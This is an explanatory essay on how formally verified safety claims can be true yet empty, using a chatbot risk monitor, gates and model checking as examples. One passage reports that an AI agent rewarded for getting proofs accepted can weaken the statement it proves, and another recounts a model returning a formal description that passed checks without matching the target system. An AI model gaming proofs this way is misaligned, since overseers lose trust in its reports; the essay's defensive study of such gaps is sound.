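# Tautological safety properties: how to tell when a verified claim constrains nothing

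## What a verifier proves, and how a true result can be empty

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a precise statement of what it should do, with a computer program checking the proof. An operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack all have proofs of this kind, and researchers now write them for AI systems too. Proofs are attractive because they cover every input, including those nobody thought of, while tests try only some. But a proof establishes only the statement proved, and some statements would be true of any system, even a dangerous one. Such a safety claim is tautological in a loose sense, because its proof is correct but gives no information about whether the system is safe.

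Suppose a company sells a monitor that assigns a risk score to each answer a chatbot is about to give. The last line of the monitor's code puts a raw number z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1 for every real z. The company proves that the risk score always lies between 0 and 1, and advertises a formally verified safety monitor. The theorem would still hold if the scoring code returned 0 for every answer, including instructions for making nerve gas. It would also hold if the monitor gave the most harmful answers the lowest scores, or picked its scores at random.

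The theorem has a little value. If other code compares the score with a threshold of 0.9, a stray value of 37 could do real damage, and a proof about the range rules that out. But the theorem doesn't establish whether harmful answers get high scores, which is what a buyer of safety monitors would worry about.

### The parts of a verification claim

A verified claim involves a system, a model, a specification and a proof. The system is what runs, including the code, the hardware and perhaps a trained neural network. The model is the mathematical description of the system that the verifier analyses, not a language model. The specification is the set of properties and assumptions against which the verifier checks the model. A property is a statement about behaviour, such as "the score never exceeds 1", and an assumption is something the proof takes as given, such as that the input is valid text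 or that memory never runs out. The proof shows that the model has the properties whenever the assumptions hold. It can't show that the model matches the system or that the properties are the ones anybody wanted.

People make many decisions before any proving starts. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a queue shared by several threads. Someone has to decide whether to prove memory safety or first-in-first-out order, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations happen in one uninterruptible step. Different answers give different theorems, and the tool will try to prove whichever one it is given.

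Most verification uses three kinds of tool. A model checker automatically explores the reachable states of a model and looks for one that breaks the property. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls using one as a student. He described a distributed protocol in a small modelling language, wrote the desired properties in logic, and gave both to the model checker SPIN. It returned a step-by-step run in which the protocol broke the specification, which meant that one or the other had a bug. Model checkers are limited by the size of the model, since the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components.

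A program verifier works on code that carries its own specification. In Dafny, a language built for the purpose, the programmer states a precondition (what must hold when a routine starts) and a postcondition (what must hold when it finishes, which Dafny writes as "ensures"), and adds hints such as loop invariants, conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. Dafny turns all this into logical formulas and hands them to an automatic solver. Here is a complete risk monitor that satisfies its postcondition:

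```
method RiskScore(answer: string) returns (r: real)
  ensures 0.0 <= r <= 1.0
{
  r := 0.0;
}
```

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, requires more work but allows more intricate arguments. A person or an AI writes the argument, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. The amount of work used to be enormous. The full development for seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle.

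### Properties as sets of behaviours

The usual formal definition of a property comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ and so on. If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever. A property P is then just a set of such sequences, the behaviours it allows, and a program has the property when every run it can produce belongs to the set:

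runs(program) ⊆ P

Assumptions shrink the left side of the inclusion to the runs that meet them. The inclusion holds trivially if P contains every sequence or if the left side contains none. The result can also be empty in many less extreme cases, where P excludes some sequences but none that anyone had reason to fear.

Alpern and Schneider then separate two classes of property by how a run can violate them. With a safety property, some "bad thing" must never happen, and every violation occurs at a definite moment after which nothing can repair it. If a run σ is outside P, then σ has a finite opening stretch α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. Their examples include mutual exclusion (two processes are never in the same critical section together) and freedom from deadlock. With a liveness property, some "good thing" must eventually happen, and it always remains possible,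 because every finite opening stretch α has a continuation β with αβ in P. Termination and the guarantee that every request eventually gets service are liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Only the property that allows every behaviour is both a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, suppose P is both and some run σ lies outside it. Because P is a safety property, σ has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to any run in P. Because P is a liveness property, every finite prefix can be extended to a run in P. These contradict each other, so no run lies outside P. A developer who proved only this property could truthfully claim to have proved both a safety property and a liveness property.

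"Safety" is therefore a technical word here, and it means much less than it does in ordinary speech. Alpern and Schneider's definition requires only that the bad thing a property rules out occur at an identifiable point, so "the monitor never prints the letter Q" is a safety property. A safety property also cannot require that anything ever happen, so programs that do nothing satisfy many of them. The standard example is partial correctness, the condition that if a program starts in a state satisfying its precondition and finishes, it finishes in a state satisfying its postcondition. According to Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, this allows every run whose first state fails the precondition and every run in which the postcondition holds whenever the program has finished. A program stuck in an endless loop is therefore partially correct with respect to every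 postcondition. Total correctness excludes such programs by also requiring termination.

To write properties down, model checkers commonly use temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. The two that matter most are "always" (written □ or G) and "eventually" (◇ or F). A company that wants a human to look at every answer its monitor flags might write

□ (flagged → ◇ reviewed)

which reads: at every moment, if an answer has a flag, then at that moment or later a reviewer looks at it. This is a liveness property. If a flag goes up at step 3 and the review comes at step 900,000, the run satisfies it, and no log of finite length could ever refute it. Put a deadline in place of "eventually", say ten steps, and it becomes a safety property that a log can refute. Either version also holds of a monitor that never flags anything.

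### Six ways for a true claim to be empty

Tolmach and Klaus mention three ways a theorem can be "true and useless": the postcondition may be weak, the assumptions may be impossible to satisfy, or the invariant may hold only because the program never reaches the interesting state. A slightly finer division is useful because the remedies differ. All the examples below concern the chatbot and its monitor.

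| Source of the emptiness | A claim someone could prove | Why it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical tautology | At every moment the answer has a flag or has no flag. | Every behaviour of every system fits. |
| Type or definition | The score is at least 0, in code that declares scores as non-negative numbers. | No value of that type could break it. |
| Condition never met | Whenever the score exceeds 1, the chatbot shuts down. | The score never exceeds 1, so the shutdown code could be missing. |
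| Contradictory assumptions | If all scores are below 0.2 and one score is above 0.8, no harmful answer gets out. | No run meets both assumptions, so any conclusion follows. |
| Property too weak | Every answer gets a score. | A monitor that scores everything 0 passes. |
| Wrong component | The database never loses a score. | The scores in it may all be wrong. |

Real instances are harder to spot than the examples in the table because they have more symbols. *The Faithfulness Gap*, a 2026 paper about translating mathematics into Lean, has an example for the tautology row. By the extreme value theorem, if f is a continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set of numbers, then there is some x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. Swapping "some x" and "every y" gives the statement that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This looks almost the same, but it needs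 neither continuity nor a bounded set, because one can always choose x = y. As *The Faithfulness Gap* points out, this version is trivially true and has nothing to do with the extreme value theorem.

A property that is true by type or definition can be a sign of good design. If a programmer chooses a data type that can't hold a negative number, the choice rules out a failure that another design would have allowed, and engineers rightly call the program correct by construction in that respect. But the credit belongs to the design, because theorems that restate what the type declarations already guarantee add nothing, however many there are.

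A claim is true but empty if its condition never comes true or its assumptions contradict each other, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The shutdown claim in the table is empty (the literature calls this a vacuous pass), but only for this monitor. It would start to constrain something if the monitor were connected to a scorer that can produce a 1.3. Contradictory assumptions make a claim empty for every system, because no system can satisfy them.

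*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example of contradictory assumptions in a translator's output. The study gave deliberately wrong steps of mathematical reasoning to programs that translate such steps into Lean. One step was "3^x = 5, therefore 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. A translator called Kimina made x a natural number, but no natural-number power of 3 equals 5. Because the assumption was impossible, the false conclusion became provable, as it would have with any other number in place of 51. When the step correctly had 45, Kimina had made x a real number, for which the equation has a solution.

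A proof about the wrong component can still be an excellent proof. A theorem that the database never loses a score may be hard to prove and worth having. It becomes empty only when someone offers it as evidence that the chatbot is harmless. The same problem arises when a formal model doesn't match the system it is supposed to describe. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used distributed database that uses a protocol named Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned more or less the description of Raft from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd but passed every check.

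The weak property, the last of the six, is the hardest to judge because weakness is relative. "The score lies between 0 and 1" rules out arithmetic errors but no failure to recognise danger. Whether that makes it empty depends on the comparison class, which is the set of alternative systems, including bad ones, that the property is tested against. A property is substantive if at least one relevant bad system in that class would fail it. People can reasonably disagree about which bad systems are relevant, but only once somebody has named them.

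By contrast, a theorem about the compression library zlib plainly excludes some programs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib in Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original data, at every compression level. A compressor that dropped one byte in a billion would fail this. The theorem has an explicit precondition that the data be smaller than 1024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, which de Moura calls an artifact of how the AI built the proof. It also doesn't require the program to make anything smaller, so an encoder that stored every file uncompressed, as the format permits, would pass. Asking which bad compressors would pass reveals these limits, but they don't count against the theorem.

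### Why the statement matters more now that proofs are cheap

For decades, proofs took so much work that people thought hard about whether they were proving the right theorem, which offered some protection against empty results. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 had taken 20 person-years as of 2009, with 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Language models have removed most of that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some of them before a proof could go through. The unpatched code failed the properties, which is decent evidence that they were substantive.

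In 2025 and 2026, several people who work on verification came to similar views about the importance of specification. Kleppmann, a computer scientist who expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, wrote that the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. De Moura thinks specification becomes the core engineering discipline once AI takes over implementation. Donaldson, who spent twelve years on formal methods before turning mainly to software testing, points out that a proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter who or what wrote it, so nobody needs to trust the language model that produced it. But the checker can't catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions beneath it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that generative AI has changed the cost of producing candidate proofs but has not, by itself, changed "the cost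 of trusting them".

Another reason for care is that language models now write specifications as well as proofs. *AI for software engineering* (2025) lists hallucination as a risk in both specifications and code. Tolmach and Klaus add that if developers reward an AI agent for getting a proof accepted, the agent can earn the reward by weakening the statement it has to prove. A human under deadline could do the same, but would usually notice. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls the result an "inconsequential proof", which leaves the bug in place.

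These writers differ over how hard the remaining job is. Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, so he counts the shift as progress, and he regards errors in translating between ordinary and formal language as a manageable risk. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, similarly would have the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement is short, and a person need only confirm that the Lean version expresses that statement. Donaldson is less sure. He quotes an old argument that the mathematics of specification is easy enough for any practising engineer, but says that in his experience writing specifications is harder than that.

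The evidence so far suggests that Miranda's picture is right about some theorems and too hopeful about others. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers that its AI had written. According to the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case the paper claims a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Anyone who took "checked in Lean" to cover the conjecture would have been wrong, and would have found this out by reading the theorem statement in the Lean file.

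Reading the statement can also take a long time. Another example from the Xena Project is a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Understanding its Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Mathematicians agree on what those definitions should be, but there is much less agreement on how to define "harmful", which would need a formal definition in any theorem that a monitor catches harmful answers.

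## Writing the claim down and naming what would break it

Many empty claims become easy to spot once someone writes them out in full. A full version states which component the claim is about, which behaviours it covers, what it assumes, and one concrete system that would violate it. For the risk monitor whose maker advertised it as formally verified, the result might look like this:

- Subject: the function that computes the risk score. The chatbot, and the code that acts on the score, are outside the proof.
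- Behaviours: for every possible answer text, the score that the function returns lies between 0 and 1.
- Assumptions: the function finishes, and the raw number z is an ordinary real number.
- Violator: a scoring function that returns 37 for the answer "hello".

Writing down the assumptions already reveals a problem. Floating-point arithmetic includes a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as 0/0. If z is NaN, the logistic function also returns NaN, which isn't between 0 and 1. Testing whether NaN exceeds a threshold always returns false, so code that blocks answers with scores above 0.9 would let an answer with a NaN score through.

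Naming the violator takes the most thought. "An unsafe monitor" is too vague, because nobody could check whether it breaks the property. It helps to start from the failure that a reader of the claim fears and check whether the property rules it out. A buyer of this monitor fears that it will give harmful answers low scores. The range property permits that, so the buyer has no reason to study the proof.

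If nobody can name any violator, the review should stop there. The author can strengthen the property, or stop presenting it as evidence of safety. Sometimes the reviewers merely lack imagination, and a verifier can help to tell the difference. In Dafny one can state the property as a lemma about an arbitrary value, with no program involved:

```
lemma CountIsNonNegative(n: nat)
  ensures n >= 0
{
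}
```

Dafny accepts this because a `nat` is by definition a whole number that is at least 0, so every program that returns a `nat` has the property. Dafny would reject a lemma that every real number lies between 0 and 1, since 37 is a counterexample.

Naming a violator is only a quick first check. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, argues that nobody can tell by inspection whether a specification rejects wrong implementations. It used an AI agent to attack its specifications with candidate programs. The agent tried twenty programs against one specification, for a bug in the web framework Django, after an earlier audit had found two wrong programs that satisfied it.

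### What makes a property substantive

A property is substantive if at least one relevant bad system fails it. To serve as evidence of safety, it should also have conditions that come up in practice, concern the component whose safety is in question, and rule out something that leads to harm. Applying any of these requirements mechanically can lead to the wrong conclusion.

At a minimum, some conceivable system must violate the property, even if it is not a system anyone would worry about. A specification fails this test if its precondition is always false or its postcondition is always true. *VerusEval* (2026) mentions both cases in a study of specifications for Rust programs. Almost every other property passes, including "the monitor never prints the letter Q", so passing means very little.

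Finding a *relevant bad* system that violates the property is harder, and one such system may not be enough. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a function that should return the largest number in an array, but its postcondition allows any sufficiently large number. A program that returned the smallest element would usually fail, but one that returned a billion for an array of small numbers would pass. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a similar mistake by a language model that had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. The model required only that the two numbers not both be even, which excludes (4, 6) but accepts (3, 6), which share the factor 3.

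Reviewers should therefore name several violators that go wrong in different ways. Reports of past failures are a good source, because people tend to leave out of the comparison class whatever they didn't think of when they wrote the specification. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes how researchers slightly patched a verified system so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and it still verified against the original specification. Presumably nobody had asked whether the specification would exclude a server that carries out the same request twice.

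A rule with a condition constrains a system only if that condition can occur in deployment. A rule about what happens when the risk score exceeds 0.9, for example, is empty if the score can never get that high. A logged score above 0.9 would show that the condition is possible, but the absence of one doesn't show that it's impossible. Some of the most valuable rules cover events that hardly ever happen. An emergency shutdown may not have fired once in ten years, but a theorem that it works can still be meaningful.

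One way to test whether a claim is about the right component is to suppose the component is perfect and ask what could still go wrong. Even if the database never loses a score, the chatbot can still explain how to make nerve gas. But this test can reject useful proofs about infrastructure. A proof about an operating system kernel doesn't show that any application is safe, but proofs about applications may depend on it, since a faulty kernel could let one program overwrite another's memory. The kernel proof counts towards the larger claim if somebody has also written down the argument that connects the two.

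Finally, someone should be able to explain in a sentence or two how a violation would cause the harm that the claim is advertised as preventing. Explaining how it could cause some harm isn't enough, because a determined author can do that for nearly any property. For the range theorem, the author could say that stray scores would confuse later code, but that isn't what worries the buyer. It is also a mistake to dismiss a property because it sounds like bookkeeping. A violation of "the program never reads past the end of a buffer" exposed passwords and private keys on a large part of the web.

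### True by type and correct by construction

That violation was Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that researchers disclosed in 2014. A client could send the server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. The code didn't check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back that byte and nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. OpenSSL is written in C, a language that doesn't check whether a read stays inside its buffer.

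Java and the safe part of Rust prevent out-of-bounds reads with type rules and runtime checks. Trying to read past the end of an array produces an error instead of leaking data. The property "This program never reads outside its buffers" excludes Heartbleed, but it is true of every program in safe Rust, so a separate proof of it for one such program would add nothing.

Specifying the comparison class resolves this apparent conflict. The property excludes no program written in safe Rust, but it excludes many other programs that could have done the same job, including programs in C, and some of those have done real damage. So an engineer can fairly cite the choice of language as a safety measure. Calling a program correct by construction compares it with other designs somebody might have chosen, while a theorem is true by type or definition once the design is fixed. A list of safety evidence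 should include the choice of language once, together with any blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust relaxes some of its guarantees.

A check that an unsigned integer is at least 0 excludes no program, because an unsigned integer can't hold a negative value in any language. The check also misses the mistake the programmer probably wanted to catch. If a shop has 3 items left and the code subtracts 5, a 32-bit unsigned integer in C wraps round to 4,294,967,294, which passes. A signed integer would hold -2, which the check would catch.

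### Compiler warnings for comparisons that are always true

Compilers can find some of these empty checks. The manual for GCC, a widely used C compiler, describes two warnings that do this in *3.9 Options to Request or Suppress Warnings*. `-Wtautological-compare` catches comparisons such as `i > i` and `(a & 16) == 10`, which is always false because the left side can only be 0 or 16. These are usually typos or reasoning mistakes, and GCC includes the warning in its common set, `-Wall`. `-Wtype-limits` catches comparisons that the range of the type already decides, such as whether an unsigned variable is below 0. GCC includes it only in the additional set, `-Wextra`.

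Programmers have often found the type-range warning more trouble than it is worth. Smets (2012) complained to a GCC mailing list that it fired on ordinary range checks, which reject a value below a named minimum or above a named maximum. When the minimum is 0 and the type is unsigned, the first comparison never rejects anything, but it would if someone later raised the minimum to 5. Because the warning was noisy in the Linux kernel, especially in macros (code templates reused with many types), Falkeborn moved it to a level that fewer developers switch on. The LLVM project turned off the Clang compiler's versions of the warning by default.

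Deleting a comparison because the compiler warns that it is always true can introduce a bug. Wennborg (2017) gives an example from the browser Chromium in *r312750*, an email discussion of a change to Clang. A function decides whether a number stands for a valid type of media device by checking that it is at least 0 and below the number of types. On some platforms the compiler stores such values as unsigned integers, so the first comparison is always true and Clang warned about it. On Windows the default is a signed integer, so deleting that comparison would let −1 pass as a valid type. Roman Lebedev, who had made the change to Clang, replied that one could declare the type as signed, and that he didn't think the warning should have to avoid such cases.

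The disagreement is about which builds to consider. Lebedev's warning is correct about the program the compiler is building, whereas Wennborg was thinking about every version people would build from the same source. Similarly, an always-true clause in a specification might be a typing error, or a guard that will matter on another platform or after the next revision. Before deleting it, the reviewer should ask its author what it was meant to exclude, and in the meantime it shouldn't count as evidence.

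Compilers catch only simple cases. A warning based only on a score's declared type cannot detect that a logistic function keeps the score between 0 and 1.

### Measuring how much a property excludes

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a statement belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" qualifies, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" doesn't. He thought a statement conveys more information when it conflicts with more possible observations, and he wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". In his account, scientists check whether a theory is tautological before they compare it with its rivals or test it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

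Verification can use a looser standard than Popper's because it doesn't depend on observation alone. For example, requiring that every flagged answer eventually gets a review rules out systems in which a flagged answer waits forever. No one can identify such a system from a finite log alone, but a verifier can find one by reasoning about its code.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They identified the information in a sentence with its content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes as the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is false. If there are N possibilities, all equally likely, and the sentence is true in k of them, the amount of information is

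log₂(N / k) bits.

Their running example is a census of three people, each of whom is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. "Person a is female" leaves 32 of them possible and so carries 1 bit. "Person a is a young man and person b is a young woman" leaves 4 and carries 4 bits. A sentence that excludes one of the 64 results carries about 0.02 bits.

A tautology excludes nothing and gets 0 bits, while a contradiction excludes everything and gets infinitely many. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted the latter result, remarking that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". If the property in a verification claim contradicts itself, no system that can run satisfies it. If the claim's assumptions contradict each other, the claim excludes nothing and gets 0 bits.

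The theory also gives 0 bits to "17 × 19 = 323", because truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world. A theorem that a particular program has some property is also a mathematical truth, so it would get 0 bits, however useful it is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew that people learn from such truths, but their measure describes an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. To apply it to a verified property, one has to imagine a reader who knows the comparison class and knows that the system has the property, but doesn't know which member of the class the system is.

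### An example with 256 gates

Suppose the monitor rates the risk of each answer as safe, doubtful, dangerous or critical. A gate assigns one of four actions to each risk level: let the chatbot continue, warn the user, hold the answer for a human, or block it. There are therefore 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible gates. Each of the properties below rules out some of them.

| Property | Gates allowed | Information |
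|---|---|---|
| The output is one of the four actions. | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 | 0 bits |
| Continue only if the level is safe. | 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 | about 1.2 bits |
| Follow a policy that permits 4, 3, 2 and 1 actions as the risk rises. | 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 | about 3.4 bits |
| Follow the policy and choose the least restrictive action it permits. | 1 | 8 bits |

The policy permits any action for a safe answer. It removes "continue" for a doubtful one, leaves only "hold" and "block" for a dangerous one, and requires "block" for a critical one. Each property in the table implies the ones above it, so the number of allowed actions can only fall down the table.

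The statement that the output is one of the four actions is empty here only because every gate in the comparison class always returns one of them. Suppose a gate could also crash at some levels and return nothing. Each level would then have five possible outcomes, which makes 5⁴ = 625 gates. The statement would exclude 369 of them and carry about 1.3 bits, slightly more than "continue only if safe" did among the original 256.

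One of the 24 gates that follow the policy blocks everything, so nobody would want to use it. Only the last property, which requires the least restrictive permitted action, excludes this gate, but it also leaves no choice about what the gate does. *DafnyCert* calls a specification strong if any two programs that verify against it must return the same output for the same valid input, and weak otherwise. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which AI agents write specifications, checks for this by trying to prove that the specification fully determines a function's return value. Requiring a single output makes sense for a function with one right answer, such as finding the largest number in an array. It makes less sense as a general standard for safety, because a policy may deliberately leave open the choice between "hold" and "block".

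### Strength over time

Counting gets harder when a property concerns whole runs of a system, since there are infinitely many runs. The usual approach compares two properties by implication and calls one weaker if it allows every run the other allows. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, point out that this leaves many pairs unranked. (GR(1) is a class of temporal formulas from which tools can build controllers automatically.) For example, a system with three on/off signals a, b and c has eight possible combinations at each step. "Always a and b" allows two of them, and "always c" allows four. Neither property implies the other, but over n steps "always a and b" allows 2ⁿ sequences and "always c" allows 4ⁿ. In the terms of the gate example, they carry 2 bits and 1 bit per step.

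Entropy, an older measure, also uses the growth rate of the number of allowed opening stretches. It can't distinguish any liveness property from a tautology, because a liveness property by definition allows every finite opening stretch. Cavezza and colleagues instead use Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size from fractal geometry. In their example, a system's only signal is a, and the formula ◇□a requires a to stay on for ever from some point. The formula's entropy is 1, the same as a tautology's, but its Hausdorff dimension is 0, because a run can't vary once a stays on for ever.

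Cavezza and colleagues' measure never ranks a stronger property as weaker, but it can give the two the same score. For example, □◇reviewed requires a reviewer to keep returning to the queue forever. It excludes every run in which the reviewer eventually stops returning, but its dimension is still 1, the same as a tautology's. They handle such requirements by also measuring the runs that violate them.

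The measure was designed for assumptions, where weaker is better because the result then covers more environments, but the property being proved should be strong. Improving a claim in one respect can therefore make it worse in the other, and *Path2Spec* (2026) has a category for pairs of specifications where neither is better on both counts. For example, one theorem might cover answers in every language but establish only that scores stay between 0 and 1, while another might establish that the monitor flags every recipe for nerve gas, but only for recipes in English. Which theorem is better depends on what the monitor is for, so they can't be ranked by a formula alone.

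### Why bits don't measure importance

In the gate example, some properties carry much more or less information than their importance would suggest. "Never continue when the level is critical" rules out what most people would consider the worst thing a gate could do, but it allows 192 of the 256 gates and so carries only 0.4 bits. "Never warn the user" allows 81 gates and carries 1.7 bits, though it might only be an interface preference. "Always block critical answers" and "always continue with critical answers" both allow 64 gates and carry 2 bits. "Always continue" allows one gate, so it carries the full 8 bits and counts as a strong specification by *DafnyCert*'s definition.

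Carnap and Bar-Hillel's calculation doesn't account for how bad each excluded gate would be, and they said that the scientific value of information did not concern them. The figures above also treat all 256 gates as equally likely, though developers seldom ship a gate that blocks safe answers and continues with critical ones. If 99 in every 100 gates that developers would produce already had some property, learning that a particular gate has it would provide about 0.01 bits of information. But the remaining gate could cause a disaster, and excluding it might justify all the work of the proof.

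The number of bits also doesn't measure anything outside the gate. Even a gate with the strongest property in the table, which follows the policy and always chooses the least restrictive action permitted, depends on the scorer that feeds it. If the scorer rates every answer as safe, the gate will let every answer through, including the instructions for nerve gas, even though the 8-bit theorem is still true.

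## Finding vacuous passes in model checking

A gate that lets a critical answer through would obviously violate the rule "whenever an answer is critical, the gate blocks it", but the rule still passes vacuously if the scorer rates every answer as safe. Finding such passes requires examining the property and the system together, and model checkers can automate most of this.

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous passes early. In *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, Beatty and Bryant (1994) describe verifying an existing 16-bit microprocessor circuit. They call the problem antecedent failure, after the antecedent, or "if" part, of an if-then rule.

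Three years later, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote their observation that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The environment is the part of the model that supplies the inputs. If it never sends the circuit a request, every rule about how the circuit handles requests will pass.

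The 20% figure is almost thirty years old and comes from one company's hardware designs. It also describes first runs, before engineers have corrected anything, so the share should be lower in a finished project. The figure is a good reason to run the check, but it isn't an estimate of the rate for software or AI systems.

### A machine with three states

Suppose an AI agent has to ask a human for permission before it sends an email. Its developers want to verify

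□ (request → ◇ grant)

which reads: whenever the agent makes a request, a grant comes at that moment or later. Their model has three states. In "idle" both signals are off, in "asking" the request signal is on, and in "approved" the grant signal is on. The table describes a working version and two faulty ones, which all start in "idle". The upper rows give the possible next states, and the lower rows give the model checker's verdicts.

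| | Working | Cannot ask | Approves automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| After idle | idle or asking | idle | approved |
| After asking | approved | approved | approved |
| After approved | idle | idle | idle or asking |
| □ (request → ◇ grant) | holds | holds | holds |
| □ (request → false) | fails | holds | fails |
| □ (true → ◇ grant) | fails | fails | holds |

All three versions satisfy the original formula. In the second version, the agent can never reach "asking", so it never makes a request that could go unanswered. In the third, an approval arrives on every second step whether or not the agent has asked.

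Under the usual definition, a formula passes vacuously if it is true of the system and contains at least one part that could be replaced with anything without making the formula false.

Nobody could try every replacement, but Kupferman and Vardi showed in 1999 that, for a single occurrence of a part, it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds with that replacement, it holds with all the others. In □ (request → ◇ grant), the replacement for "◇ grant" is the constant false. The formula □ (request → false) holds only if no request ever occurs, and in that case □ (request → X) holds for every X.

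The hardest replacement for "request" is the constant true, because "◇ grant" must then hold at every moment. In general, a part under an even number of negations is replaced with false, and a part under an odd number with true. "Request → ◇ grant" is shorthand for "¬request ∨ ◇ grant", so "request" is under one negation and "◇ grant" is under none.

Replacing "◇ grant" with false tests whether requests ever occur, which exposes the version that cannot make requests. Replacing "request" with true tests whether grants depend on requests. The property then simplifies to □ ◇ grant, which means that grants keep coming forever, and the version that approves automatically satisfies it. The working version fails both modified properties, so its pass on the original is not vacuous.

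Each replacement requires another run of the model checker. Only the atomic parts, here "request" and "grant", need replacing, because if none of those replacements passes, no replacement of a larger part will pass either. Replacing "grant" with false has the same effect as replacing "◇ grant" with false, since false never becomes true. This formula needs two extra runs, and one with forty atomic parts would need forty. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues (2010), in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, say the technique is effective but takes a relatively large amount of computation for this reason. They avoid some of the runs by analysing the proof that the first successful run produced.

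### Interesting witnesses

When a property fails, a model checker normally returns an execution that violates it, which engineers can study. They often get nothing to study when the property holds, but the extra runs of a vacuity check can give them something.

In the working version, □ (request → false) fails, and the counterexample is a run that goes from "idle" to "asking". The run can only continue to "approved", so in the complete run the agent makes a request and gets a grant. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. Every run of this machine satisfies the original formula, so any run that breaks the strengthened formula shows that the replaced part matters. The counterexample for the other replacement is a run that stays in "idle" forever and never reaches a grant, which shows that a grant isn't guaranteed without a request.

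Witnesses are worth reading even when the check reports a non-vacuous pass, because a single request anywhere in the model is enough to produce that verdict. If the only run with a request passes through a state that the developers believed impossible, they can find a bug from the witness that they would have missed by reading only the verdict.

Some properties need more than one run as a witness. Branching-time logics such as CTL can express both what a system must always do and which states it can reach. *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2004) extends interesting witnesses to every CTL formula. For "it is possible to reach a state where a or b holds", the witness may consist of two runs, one leading to a and one to b.

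### What a thorough check found in 88 models

IBM's original method replaced only one part of each formula and worked for a restricted class of formulas. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi (2002) tested whether replacing every atomic part was worth the effort. They checked 588 formulas on 88 models, ranging from bus protocols to tic-tac-toe.

Of these formulas, 470 passed. Purandare and Somenzi generated 2,880 replacements, and 547 of them (19%) also passed. The replacements that passed were in 100 of the 470 passing formulas, about one in five, across 35 models. IBM's method applied to 411 of the 588 formulas and reported vacuous passes for 34 of those, in 8 models.

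The thorough check counts many passes that IBM's method would have missed, so the similarity between these numbers and IBM's 20% is partly a coincidence. Five of the 88 models produced more than 60% of the surviving replacements, while most models produced none.

One of the models was a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles to produce a result, so its properties tended to have the form "whenever p holds, q holds three cycles later". IBM's method would replace q with false. The new formula would fail because p occurs, so the method would report no problem.

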